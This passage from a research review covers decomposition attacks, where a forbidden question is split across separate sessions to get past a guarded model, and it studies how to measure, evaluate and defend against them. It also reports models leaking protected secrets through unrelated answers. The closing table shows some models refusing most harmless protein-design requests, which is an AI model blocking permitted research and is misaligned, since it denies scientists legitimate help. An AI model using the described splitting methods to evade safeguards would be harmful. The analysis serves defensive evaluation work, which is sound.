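measured in nats. The logarithm depends only on how many times the belief has grown. On its own, it would give the same score to an attacker who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009, since both beliefs grow ninefold. But the first attacker is now nearly sure, and the second would still almost certainly reject the right answer. Multiplying by the final belief separates them, with 1.98 nats for the first and 0.02 for the second.

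The employee starts by giving each of the four firms a 25% probability. The director's trips to Oslo rule out Dogwood, and the lawyers' work in shipping rules out Cedar. The accounting clue is less reliable because the finance team might be studying American rules for another reason, so the employee ends up 90% sure of Birch and gives Alder the remaining 10%.

| Answers so far | Belief in Birch | Leakage since the start |
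|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0 |
| travel | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| travel, lawyers | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| travel, lawyers, accounting | 0.90 | 1.15 |

Complete certainty would score 1.39 nats. The scores for separate steps don't add up to the total. Measured from a belief of 0.5, the accounting answer leaks 0.53 nats, and adding the earlier 0.35 gives only 0.88. The total is higher because it weights the growth in belief from all three answers, including the first two, by the final belief. An evaluator therefore has to keep the original belief and score the whole set of answers against it.

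Multiplying by the final belief can also understate useful progress. If the target could be any of 10,000 firms and the answers narrow it down to 100, the leakage is only 0.05 nats, even though someone with the time to investigate 100 firms would consider most of the work done.

### Averages, and a limit on them

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Glukhov and colleagues average the score over the answers it could give. Let *h* stand for one possible set of answers and *A* for the set of forbidden conclusions. The expected leakage is

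*L* = Σₕ Pr(*h*) Σ_{*a* in *A*} *p*₁(*a* | *h*) ln(*p*₁(*a* | *h*) / *p*₀(*a*)).

For example, if the assistant gives the three telling answers half the time and otherwise says nothing useful, the expected leakage is half of 1.15, or 0.58 nats.

This formula is the same as ordinary mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, except that it leaves out the permissible conclusions, because a provider doesn't mind if an attacker becomes confident of something harmless. If the employee becomes certain that the target is Alder, the sum over all four firms is 1.39 nats, the same as if the employee were certain it was Birch. The sum for Birch alone is zero, which fits the company's interest better.

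But the same choice makes misleading answers look safe. An assistant that falsely told everyone the finance director was in Hamburg would protect Birch well, but it would also send honest colleagues to the wrong city.

The limit, called information censorship, requires expected leakage to stay within an allowance ε for every set of *k* questions, where *k* is the maximum number allowed, and for every starting belief in an agreed collection. Testing every set is impractical, because even 100 possible questions give about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. The provider would rather limit each answer separately and know how the limits add up.

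### How limits on single answers add up

The composition theorem is meant to provide this. If no single answer has an expected leakage above ε, it states that *k* answers together satisfy

*L*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ) ≤ *k*ε + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₖ,

where *Dⱼ* measures how strongly the *j*th answer depends on the earlier ones once the truth is fixed.

These dependency terms can account for the whole leak. Suppose the company marks the state of the deal in its calendar with two flags, each equally likely to be red or blue. Different colours mean that the deal is on, and matching colours mean that it is off. The employee thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and the company wants to keep the answer secret. Either flag alone reveals nothing, but both together show whether the deal is on, which leaks 0.69 nats. Here ε is zero and the dependency term is 0.69, because anyone who knows whether the deal is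 on can work out one flag's colour from the other's.

To use the theorem, the provider has to estimate the dependency terms, which requires knowing how the answers fit together. A filter that evaluates one answer at a time lacks this information.

The takeover example contradicts the paper's claim that if the truth fully determines each answer, the dependency terms are zero and leakage should simply add up. If the employee now takes the accounting clue at face value too, each answer alone raises the belief in Birch from a quarter to a third and leaks 0.10 nats, so the theorem's limit for all three is 0.29 nats. Together they identify Birch and leak 1.39 nats. The answers also exceed the limit when averaged over the four firms that might be the target, leaking 0.35 nats against a limit of 0.22.

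The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which replaces a sum over the forbidden conclusions with a sum over all conclusions. The theorem holds when every conclusion is forbidden, as with the flags, but it is then a theorem about ordinary mutual information. By that measure, the answer to each of the employee's questions reveals 0.56 nats on average, the limit for three questions is 1.69, and the true total is 1.39. A provider could safely use this version, since the information leaked about forbidden conclusions never exceeds the total leaked on average, but doing so would mean using the measure that the paper rejects as too strict.

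The theorem also assumes that the questions are fixed in advance, but in the same paper's attack, the attacker writes the second batch of questions after reading the answers to the first.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a related problem, in which several models pass work down a chain and each has its own secret. They show that if each output reveals at most ε about that model's secret, the final output of *N* models reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε about all the secrets, or 31ε for five models. This limit seems far too pessimistic. If the public inputs are unrelated to the secrets, the usual rules for mutual information give a limit of 5ε for five models. Both results assume that the secrets are independent, so neither covers a decomposition attack, where all the answers relate to the same secret.

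### Random refusals and their price

To show that a provider could meet the limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive surveys. The system passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as a blank. The probability is

*t* = ε / (expected leakage from the most revealing question),

or 1 if that fraction is larger than 1.

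If the most revealing question leaks 1.15 nats and the allowance is 0.1, *t* is 0.087, so about 9% of answers get through. If ten questions share the allowance, each gets 0.01 nats and fewer than 1% of answers get through. Even this assumes that leakage adds up across questions, which it may not.

Blank responses are useless to an honest user, so the assistant becomes less useful in proportion to how many it gives. A secretary who asked ten times where the finance director was travelling would have about an 8% chance of getting an answer. The assistant answers every question at the rate set for the most revealing one, so it would also withhold the canteen menu more than 99% of the time.

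The defence limits average leakage, so some attackers can still learn the whole secret. If each attacker asks one question and the leakage allowance is 0.1, about one in eleven gets the full answer and the rest get nothing. That may be far too many if the secret would do great harm in anyone's hands. An attacker with several accounts can also keep asking until one of them gets the answer, unless the provider treats the accounts as one.

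Information theorists have criticised mutual information for a similar reason. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proposes maximal leakage, which measures how much an observation improves the chance of guessing a secret, and proves that this gain can exceed any fixed multiple of the mutual information. If an assistant's answer about whether the deal is on is right 60% of the time, the employee's chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 60%, but the mutual information is only 0.02 nats. Expected leakage is also 0.02 nats, because both conclusions are forbidden. An allowance of 0.1 nats, which sounds strict, would let the assistant be right 72% of the time.

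### When a safe reply isn't safe

Randomised response depends on replies that reveal nothing about the secret. A blank reply works if it is equally likely whatever the secret is. An ordinary refusal may leak information because the decision to refuse can depend on the secret, as work on query auditing showed for databases.

A language model can leak a secret through its answers to unrelated requests. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a secret number with instructions to protect it. All eight refused to reveal it when asked. The researchers then collected the models' answers to ordinary requests and trained a small model to guess the number from them. They measured how much uncertainty about the number remained, starting from 6.64 bits for a random two-digit number. With the most revealing prompts and the best guessing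 method, only 0.54 bits remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked almost nothing.

The researchers think the models leak because they avoid the protected number even where it should turn up by chance. The company assistant would do the same if it never used Birch as an example of an Oslo shipping firm, however often someone asked for one. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models, and the order among the leaky ones is unclear. Leakage also varied with the instruction. Guesses at Claude Opus 4.6's protected number were no better than chance when the instruction was terse, but got 64% of the digits right when it was long and emphatic.

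These secrets were in the models' instructions, just as the takeover is in the assistant's files. The experiment doesn't test whether a model that avoids a dangerous subject still reveals what it learned about that subject in training. It does show that a provider can't assume an answer is safe just because it doesn't contain the secret.

### What honest users can still learn

Randomised response is a crude defence, so its cost doesn't show what a better one would cost. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every defence that keeps leakage from a single answer within ε. What an honest user can learn from that answer is at most the sum of three quantities:

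- the allowance ε;
- whatever the user would still not know if someone settled the forbidden question for them;
- whatever the answer reveals about permissible conclusions.

The provider must compute this sum for every forbidden question and every starting belief in the collection, and the smallest result is the limit.

Someone who knew the takeover target still wouldn't know what is for lunch, so the second quantity is large for the canteen menu and the limit allows a full answer. The finance director's destination, however, follows from the target in this example, so the secretary can learn only what the allowance permits and what the answer reveals about the other three firms. The trade-off is therefore severe only where useful and forbidden knowledge overlap. A defence that could tell the two questions apart would lose much less than random blanks do, but it would need to know which facts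 bear on the secret.

Huang and colleagues found that instructing GPT-6.1-Sol to protect privacy cut its inferred leakage from 40.8% to 25.2%, while the share of tasks it completed properly barely changed, from 95.1% to 94.8%. They measured leakage only on tasks that didn't require the sensitive fact, so withholding it would do little to hurt task completion.

Blocking leaks interferes more with harmless use when honest and dishonest users combine the same kind of facts. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) divided records among several assistants so that no single assistant could reveal the sensitive fact. It tested 119 scenarios with both sensitive and harmless conclusions. When the assistants only reasoned before answering, two of the three models tested blocked just 31% to 39% of sensitive questions, and harmless tasks succeeded 64% to 76% of the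 time. When each assistant also tried to guess what the questioner was after, blocking rose to 89% to 97%, but success on harmless tasks fell to 53% to 62%. When the assistants shared their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive questions, and harmless tasks succeeded 66% to 70% of the time.

Patil and colleagues give the attacker a correct plan for combining the facts, so a real attacker would probably do worse. They score only whether the final conclusion is right, which avoids having to measure belief. They also record whether the attacker collected every fact in the plan. If it did and still reached a wrong conclusion, its reasoning failed, and the result should not be credited to the defence.

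### The list of forbidden answers

To calculate leakage, someone has to list the forbidden answers. This is easy for the company and for a multiple-choice test, but a model provider can't list every dangerous conclusion, which is also a problem for inference controls.

Even for a single dangerous procedure, the list of forbidden outputs would have to contain every text that teaches it, including every paraphrase and every version with a harmless spelling mistake. The provider would also have to decide how to treat texts that are mostly right. The definition allows a set of any size, but nobody can list every text in this set or measure an attacker's belief in each one, so *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* has judges compare finished answers instead.

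Fairoze and colleagues have the same difficulty with much smaller secrets. Their method needs a finite list of possible values, and they leave free-text secrets to later work. Their attacker also must know how many digits the secret has.

Company secrets seem closest to a case where the measure could work, because the forbidden answers are facts in known files and an evaluator can at least write them down. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) has 1,001 research questions that an agent can answer only by searching both a company's private files and the web. An outsider who sees the web searches may be able to combine them to work out what is in the files, even if no single search reveals it. For example, an assistant researching a takeover might look up Oslo shipping firms one day and American accounting rules the next. The six open-weight models tested frequently leaked company information in this way, and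 training them only to do the task better made them leak more.

### Whose beliefs to measure

The score depends on what the attacker believed at the start. The same three answers that leak 1.15 nats to the employee would leak 0.11 to a banker who was already 80% sure of Birch, and 6.1 to someone who started with a thousand equally likely firms and also ended up 90% sure. If the provider has to protect against that last person too, an allowance of 0.1 nats lets through fewer than 2% of answers.

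*Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) raises the same objection to mutual information, which can't be calculated without a known prior. A language model provider needs to choose a prior and also model how the attacker interprets the answers, since the trip to Oslo means nothing to someone without the table of firms.

In the WMDP experiments, belief means the probability that the attacking model gives to each option. This probability is easy to read off, but language models can be badly overconfident. A model that jumps to 99% on thin evidence scores higher than a more careful model that learned just as much. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that different starting probabilities make it hard to compare attacking models. They mostly compare methods using the same attacking model, which is safer.

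The score can also be higher for an attacker who is more badly misled. If the answers lower the employee's belief in Birch from 0.25 to 0.1, the leakage is −0.09 nats, but if they lower it to zero, the leakage is zero. The effect is small, since a starting belief of 0.25 can never produce a score below about −0.09. Still, a few negative scores can partly cancel real leaks in an average, so it helps to report how many attackers changed from a wrong answer to the right one, as the version of the paper published in 2025 does.

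### Counting the questions an attacker needs

If each answer leaks only a little, a provider might want to know how many questions an attacker would need. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose that the number is at least

log₂(1/*e*) / *I*,

where *e* is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept and *I* is the ordinary mutual information, in bits, between one reply and what the attacker wants to know. Halving the leakage per reply would double the number of questions.

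The formula can't be right as a strict minimum. If the assistant replied "Birch", the employee would gain two bits and need no more questions, yet the formula gives a minimum of four questions for a 1% chance of failure. It makes more sense as a rough rule for weak, noisy clues, where an attacker has to collect many before reaching a conclusion.

Experiments on seven models support the rough rule for attacks that adapted to earlier replies, which needed about half as many queries when the leakage doubled. Attackers who saw only the answers needed around a thousand queries. Those who also saw the word probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. Attacks that ignored earlier replies did not follow the rule.

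However, these attackers wanted to produce a harmful output, extract hidden instructions or recover a text that the model had supposedly forgotten. In each case, a program could check a single output to see whether the attack had succeeded. The results are therefore about the first kind of attacker, and a thousand queries is not a useful estimate for the employee, who needed three.

### Readers trained to find leaks

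For the second kind of attacker, the measured leakage depends on how good the reader is. A weak reader misses clues, so a low score may only mean that no reader skilled enough has been tried. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with two readers and an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6 that stored personal facts about a user. One reader was a language model that looked for the facts in the wording of the assistant's messages. The other was a small model trained on many such messages to detect whether a given fact had been in the assistant's memory.

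Each reader's score was the share of present facts it detected minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reported. The trained reader scored 0.319 and the ordinary reader 0.058. Much of this gap arose because the ordinary reader was far more cautious. At the ordinary reader's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the trained reader found 14% of the present facts, compared with 8% for the ordinary reader. The difference is still clear, though the test used only one user's profile.

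An evaluator who relies on an untrained reader will therefore tend to underestimate leakage. Training a better reader requires many examples with known secrets. These are easy to produce for invented users with invented illnesses, but for dangerous knowledge, someone would first have to decide what the reader should look for.

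## Scoring the reassembled result across separate sessions

Leakage scores measure what an attacker comes to believe. Evaluators can instead run the whole attack and grade the result. They then only need to recognise a successful result, not list every forbidden conclusion. But a high grade means little if the attacker would have done as well without the guarded model, or if the grader can't tell a working result from one that only looks plausible.

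### Building the test

Suppose evaluators test the company assistant on 50 invented takeovers, each with its own files and four candidate firms. They fix the tasks and grading rule in advance so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. They first ask the assistant directly for each target and drop any takeover whose target it reveals. For the rest, a local model splits the question into pieces, and software sends each piece in a new session with no memory, chat history or shared folder. The local model then combines the answers outside the assistant and names a firm. The evaluators grade only that name, so they give no credit for clever questions or for refusals that don't change it.

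The local model also has to attempt the same 50 takeovers without the assistant. Uplift is the difference between the two success rates. If the local model names the right firm 34 times with the assistant and 13 times without, the rates are 68% and 26%, and the uplift is 42 percentage points.

Using the same tasks in both runs also shows where help made the result worse. The net gain of 21 takeovers might be 24 that the local model solved only with help, minus three that it solved only without help. In that case, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 25 to 59 points, so the estimate from 50 tasks is rough.

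The run without the guarded model should represent the attacker's best alternative. Brown and colleagues say that web searches and unrestricted open-weight models are enough to solve most existing safety tests. Their baseline is a local model without web search, so an attacker with a search engine might gain less from the guarded model than their figures suggest.

Evaluators also have to decide what information the joining model may use. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* forbids it from using outside knowledge and instructs it to say when the answers are insufficient. This makes it easier to attribute differences between results to the model that answered the questions. But the employee's table of four firms is outside knowledge, and the answers are useless without it. The rule is therefore better suited to comparing answering models than to estimating what an attacker could achieve.

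### Choosing tasks that can show uplift

Brown and colleagues require each test question to be one that weak models fail, guarded models refuse, and a strong model that doesn't refuse can answer. Without the last condition, a failed attack may only mean that the question has no good answer.

Checking the last condition takes a strong model with few or no refusals. Developers often have an unreleased one, which attackers can't use.

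GPT-4.1 wrote the candidates by rewriting WMDP questions, and the team then applied one filter for each condition.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Claude refuses the question | 1,227 |
| Small models get it wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 in biology, plus a few in cybersecurity |

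An appendix gives a different starting number, 7,500 candidates in three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. After the first round, the team listed ten biology topics that the questions had missed and asked for more questions on those. The rounds left 15, 26 and 16 questions, and the team removed seven that were too similar to others. On either count, about 1% of the candidates survived.

The team also tried starting from hard mathematics questions and from standard jailbreak requests, but neither produced a question that was both difficult and refused.

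The ranking of ten models that rarely refuse on the new questions closely matched their ranking on other biology tests, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP. This suggests that the new questions measure skill in biology. This comparison is slightly circular, though, because strong models supplied the answer key, and other strong models will tend to agree with them even where the key is wrong.

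The conditions hold only for the models that the team used as filters. The small models were Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B. The larger Qwen2.5-72B answers 68% of the questions correctly by itself and only 78% with help from GPT-5. Claude refused all the questions, but o3-mini answered most of them correctly when asked directly. A question set like this needs rebuilding for each new pair of models, and it goes out of date as open-weight models improve. When the team put a much smaller model in the "weak" role, the same procedure produced 126 easier questions.

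### Separating the consultant from the scaffolding

The biology test by Russinovich and colleagues shows how much a missing control can distort the result. It covers eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack, with five prompts per step and five runs per prompt. A specialist wrote a 100-point grading scheme for each step, and a language model graded the answers.

The local model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 62.3 on average when given the prompts directly. With scaffolding, meaning software and instructions that help it split up and organise the work, it scored 75.3. When it could also consult a guarded model, it scored 83.1. Of the total gain of 20.8 points, 13 came with the scaffolding and 7.8 with the guarded model, so comparing only the first and last scores would overstate the guarded model's contribution.

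A comparison with direct requests would be even more misleading. GPT-5.5 scored about zero when asked directly, because safeguards stopped nearly all requests. The increase from zero to 83.1 is almost useless as a measure of GPT-5.5's contribution, since Gemma could score 75.3 without it.

The smaller gain of 7.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is about three standard errors above zero even if the five runs of each prompt count as one. GPT-5.5 added 13.6 points on one of the eight steps and nothing on another. On two steps, it added more than the scaffolding had.

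Some of the 13-point gain from scaffolding may have come from the grading scheme. The scaffolded model also received context from that scheme, so it could include material that would earn credit without knowing any more biology. Both scaffolded conditions had this advantage, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them. But an attacker has no grading scheme and might gain less from the scaffolding than Gemma did.

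The consultations may also have helped just by making Gemma do more work, since each run required at least ten of them. Brown and colleagues controlled for this in their test by having the weak model answer its own subquestions. Letting Gemma consult a copy of itself would control for it here.

The biology tasks also don't meet all three of Brown and colleagues' conditions. Gemma could already do much of the work, and the blocked requests prevented anyone from measuring GPT-5.5's score without safeguards. Unlike the cybersecurity tests in the same paper, the biology test therefore can't show what share of the gap between the two models consultation closed.

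### One model as consultant and judge

Russinovich and colleagues used two guarded models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, as consultants. Grok-4.3 was also the judge, so it graded work it had helped produce.

Models may favour their own outputs when they act as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) defines this self-bias as systematically scoring one's own outputs higher than other models' outputs that a reliable independent judge rates as equally good. The independent judge is needed because a strong model may give its own answers high scores simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a model gives each of its own answers with a trusted score for the same answer.

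Self-bias may be less common than early studies suggested. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a judge that can't answer a question may also misjudge other answers to it, whoever wrote them. When the paper accounted for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge selections of story constraints, which show no writing style. The models' preference for their own selections disappeared when they didn't know who had made them. With labels, judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered the scores of the others, even when the labels were false.

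In the biology test, Gemma wrote the final text, and the average score was 83.1 whether the consultant was Grok or GPT-5.5. The equal scores are evidence against strong favouritism by the judge, although a bias towards Grok could have hidden better help from GPT-5.5. Keeping the consultant's name from the judge is an easy precaution.

However, it doesn't prevent shared mistakes. Grok, as the consultant, can give Gemma false information and then, as the judge, approve an answer that repeats it. A judge from a third company would catch more of these errors, but probably not all, since models are trained on similar text. A human specialist also analysed the answers, but the reported scores are Grok's.

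### Comparing graders

The tests of decomposition attacks use several kinds of grader, which make different mistakes.

| Grader | What it checks | Used in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | whether the attacker chose the right option | Brown and colleagues | rewards lucky guesses and any errors in the key |
| Executable test | whether a program does what the task requires | *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* | works only for tasks that software can check |
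| Specialist's rubric | how many points a judge awards under a written scheme | Russinovich and colleagues | depends on the judge's knowledge |
| Keyword rubric | whether expected technical terms appear | Kaunismaa and colleagues | overlooks wrong steps |
| Anchored comparison | how each part compares with a reference answer | Kaunismaa and colleagues | the judge can miss or invent errors |
| Panel of judges | which of two results gives more practical help | *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* | picks a winner even if neither result works |

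Kaunismaa and colleagues compared two of these graders. They had first used a keyword rubric from earlier work. To make such a rubric, researchers have an unrestricted model write many answers to a task, then list technical terms that often appear in them. A new answer's score is the number of those terms it contains. For descaling a kettle, the terms might be "vinegar", "one hour" and "rinse twice". Instructions to rinse the kettle twice and then leave vinegar in it for an hour would get full marks, even though the rinsing should come last.

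Anchored comparison replaces the word count with a judge, which is a language model. Another language model first identifies three or four subgoals that good answers share, such as dissolving the limescale and removing the vinegar. The judge then compares how the new answer and a reference answer handle each subgoal. The result is a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means as good as the reference. The reference answers don't have to be correct, because they are only a fixed point for comparison. The judge sometimes invents errors, so the researchers average the scores over several references and several runs.

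GPT-4.1 then planted realistic mistakes in good answers, for example by putting steps in the wrong order. The keyword rubric lowered the score for 10.5% of the mistakes. Anchored comparison did much better, at 50.9%, but still missed about half.

Another check used expert-vetted journal procedures for making harmless chemicals. These should have scored well, but they contained only about 40% of the keywords, the same as answers from Llama 3.3 70B, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82%. The rubric seems to have given higher scores to answers that resembled a strong language model's. Anchored comparison ranked the journal procedures first, with a score of 4.6, followed by Claude's answers with 2.6 and Llama's with 0.8.

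Human experts also compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight harmful tasks. Anchored comparison agreed with the experts on 88% of pairs, and the keyword rubric on 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed on 72%, about four pairs fewer than the keyword rubric, a difference that could easily be chance.

The 88% figure is higher than the 50.9% because the two measure different skills. The pairs behind the 88% came from models of different strengths, and a grader can often recognise the stronger model's answer without noticing a mistake that would ruin it. Noticing the mistake matters more for judging danger.

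The choice of grader can also change a paper's main result. After training on Claude's harmless answers, Llama recovered 38.8% of the gap when graded by anchored comparison, but 61.5% when graded by the keyword rubric.

These error rates don't apply directly to Russinovich and colleagues' rubrics, which a specialist designed to measure practical use. Planting mistakes in the biology answers would show how many their judge catches.

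A panel of judges reduces the influence of any single model's quirks, but raw percentages can overstate how much the judges agree. In the 600-goal comparison, at least three of the four judges agreed on a winner between Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.2 for 81% of goals. Four judges choosing at random would do so 62.5% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all judges always agree, was only 0.07 for this pair of models and at most 0.43 for any pair.

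Executable tests avoid most of these problems because a program passes or fails regardless of how confident, long or familiar it looks. For tasks that software can't check, a reasonable compromise is to use a judge who doesn't know which model helped, and to report how many planted mistakes that judge catches.

### Obtaining the pieces and making them work

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* distinguishes abstract success, where the attacker gets an answer to every piece, from realised success, where every answer works and so does the joined result. The employee has abstract success after learning about Oslo, shipping and American accounting rules, but may still name the wrong firm if the finance director was only visiting a sister in Oslo.

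The researchers used programming tasks with a test for each piece and another for the finished program. A task qualified only if two guarded models refused the full task, an unrestricted local model couldn't complete it alone, and the answers to the separate pieces passed every test when joined. They sent each piece only once.

They screened 491 tasks this way. The guarded models refused all of them, and the local model produced a valid plan for splitting each one. Only 262 tasks qualified, because in the other 229 a piece or the finished program didn't work. An evaluator who checked only the refusals and the plans would have counted nearly twice as many successful attacks.

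Small failure rates can produce a loss of this size. If each of four pieces works 90% of the time and joining them also succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time.

In their experiments on defences, the researchers nevertheless count abstract success. A defence shouldn't get credit when the guarded model happens to write faulty code, because the next attempt might work. This is sensible for comparing defences, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it is. Without any defence, abstract success is 100% by construction, and the experiments use only tasks that had already worked when split into pieces, so the figure isn't a success rate for harmful tasks in general.

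### From a score to harm

Even realised success is only a test result. Russinovich and colleagues warn against reading their biology scores as operational success, because a better text may not make anyone more able to act. A score of 83 out of 100 does not mean that a plan has an 83% chance of working. A cake recipe that scores nine out of ten can still fail if its one error is listing salt instead of sugar.

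Their test also scores the eight steps separately. An attacker would have to complete every necessary step and make the steps fit together, so the weakest step could matter more than the average. The attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid getting caught. Programs that pass executable tests are closer to real use, but they run in a closed environment.

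Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. It can show whether the guarded model's answers contain usable knowledge, but not whether a person would understand them, trust the right ones and carry out the work by hand. Human uplift studies more directly measure how much a model helps people with a task, but they are slower and more expensive.

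Harm also depends on how many people try and what they do if they succeed. With the uplift of 42 percentage points from the invented takeovers, the assistant would cause less than one extra leak a year if two employees tried each year, and 42 if a hundred did.

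## Where misuse and legitimate research ask the same questions

In a decomposition attack, the attacker picks pieces that the provider has good reason to answer, so the requests overlap with honest ones. In biology, this overlap exists even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

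### Why rare attacks cause many false alarms

Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attack requests while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. For every 100,000 requests, it flags about 1,000 honest ones and an average of 0.9 attack requests, or roughly 1,100 honest requests for each attack request. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about nine honest requests in a million.

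Intrusion detection has the same difficulty, which Stefan Axelsson described in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy. If a service with 100 million requests a day flagged 1% of them for human review, reviewers would have a million flags to check each day. At five minutes each, that would take about 10,000 full-time staff.

Nobody knows what share of real requests belongs to attacks. Some classifiers also raise far fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary customer traffic, and at that rate the detector would flag about 56 honest requests for each attack request. But an average over all traffic can conceal a much higher refusal rate for a small group. If biologists sent one request in a thousand and the classifier blocked half of those, the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

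The calculation also assumes that the detector can distinguish attack requests from honest ones fairly well. A good split prevents this, as with the question about the finance director's travel.

### Matching attack pieces with harmless requests

The 11,393 harmless requests in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* match the 365 functions needed for 91 of its programming tasks, about four functions per task. Language models generated these requests by moving the attacker's requests into innocent settings and varying the language, organisation and tone. A harmless request stayed in the set only if the guarded model's answer to it passed the same test as the answer to the attacker's request. In the takeover example, a trainee's question about which accounting rules to study might match the employee's question about those rules.

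Five of the eight detectors the researchers tried were good at distinguishing requests for these functions from ordinary traffic, with an area under the curve of 0.97 to 0.99. Several also appeared to separate the attacker's requests from the matched ones, but only because all the matched requests shared a block of introductory text. Without that text, all eight scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on this comparison, close to guessing. The good detectors could identify a request's technical purpose, but not what the user would do with the answer.

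Models wrote the matching harmless requests for these functions, so the experiment shows that such requests are possible but doesn't measure how often honest people make them. The researchers also kept only tasks with at least ten matches for every function, which left 91 of the 262 that had qualified. If real attacks often include a piece that few honest people want, they will be easier to stop than the attacks in the experiment.

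### The price of stopping an attack in one attempt

The same researchers prove how much protection a provider can gain by blocking harmless requests. Suppose that in one month 999 colleagues ask the assistant about the director's travel, 60 ask about the lawyers and 20 ask about accounting rules. The employee asks each question once and needs all three answers, so the company only has to withhold one. It should choose the one the fewest colleagues want. Refusing every question about accounting rules stops the employee but also turns away 20 colleagues.

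If the company is willing to turn away only five colleagues a month on average, it can refuse all accounting questions in one month in four, chosen at random. The employee then succeeds 75% of the time.

With several tasks to protect, the provider finds the function in each task that has the fewest matched requests. The sum of those smallest numbers is *D*, the number of harmless requests it must block to stop every task. If *B* is the number it expects to block, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is

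1 − *B*/*D*,

or zero once *B* reaches *D*. The result holds because the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that function. Blocking it with probability *r* therefore means blocking the harmless ones at the same average rate. A more intelligent classifier wouldn't change this, since the proof already lets the provider know exactly which function each request is for.

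Stopping all 91 tasks requires blocking *D* = 1,998 of the 11,393 matched requests, or 17.5%. If a provider is willing to block only 1% of them, about 114 requests, the attacker still has a 94% success rate. A provider that doesn't mind which tasks it stops can stop a quarter of them by blocking 2.2% of matched requests, because some tasks include a function with few matches.

The share of legitimate requests a provider must refuse to block every harmful task depends on how common the pieces of those tasks are relative to each other, not on how many people use the service. If every piece matched equally many legitimate requests, full protection would mean refusing about a quarter of those requests. An attacker therefore benefits from avoiding plans with an unusual piece, since the provider can refuse that piece without turning away many legitimate users. The provider benefits when several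 tasks share a piece, because refusing it disrupts all of them.

These percentages apply only to honest requests that overlap with an attack. If one honest request in a thousand overlaps, blocking 17.5% of the overlapping requests affects less than 0.02% of honest traffic. That share is small, but the same people are refused repeatedly. In the formal limit on how useful answers can be under a leakage allowance, the loss of usefulness also occurs where useful and forbidden knowledge overlap.

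In practice, the provider would probably have to block more requests and would prevent less harm than the theorem suggests. It needs a list of the tasks to stop, and each new kind of task adds requests that it may have to block. The theorem also counts an attack as stopped if a single piece is missing, but an employee who never gets the accounting answer has still narrowed four firms down to Alder and Birch. Finally, the theorem allows only one attempt. Being able to retry helps the attacker, although the provider can benefit from recognising returning users.

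### Refusals of ordinary research

Some guarded models already refuse a large share of legitimate biology questions. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differ only in the protein: a human protein with no biosecurity concerns, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one that is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled pathogen. The models also received 15 openly harmful requests with no research justification. Each model received every request five times. The table shows the percentage of requests that seven of the models refused.

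| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or controlled pathogen | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

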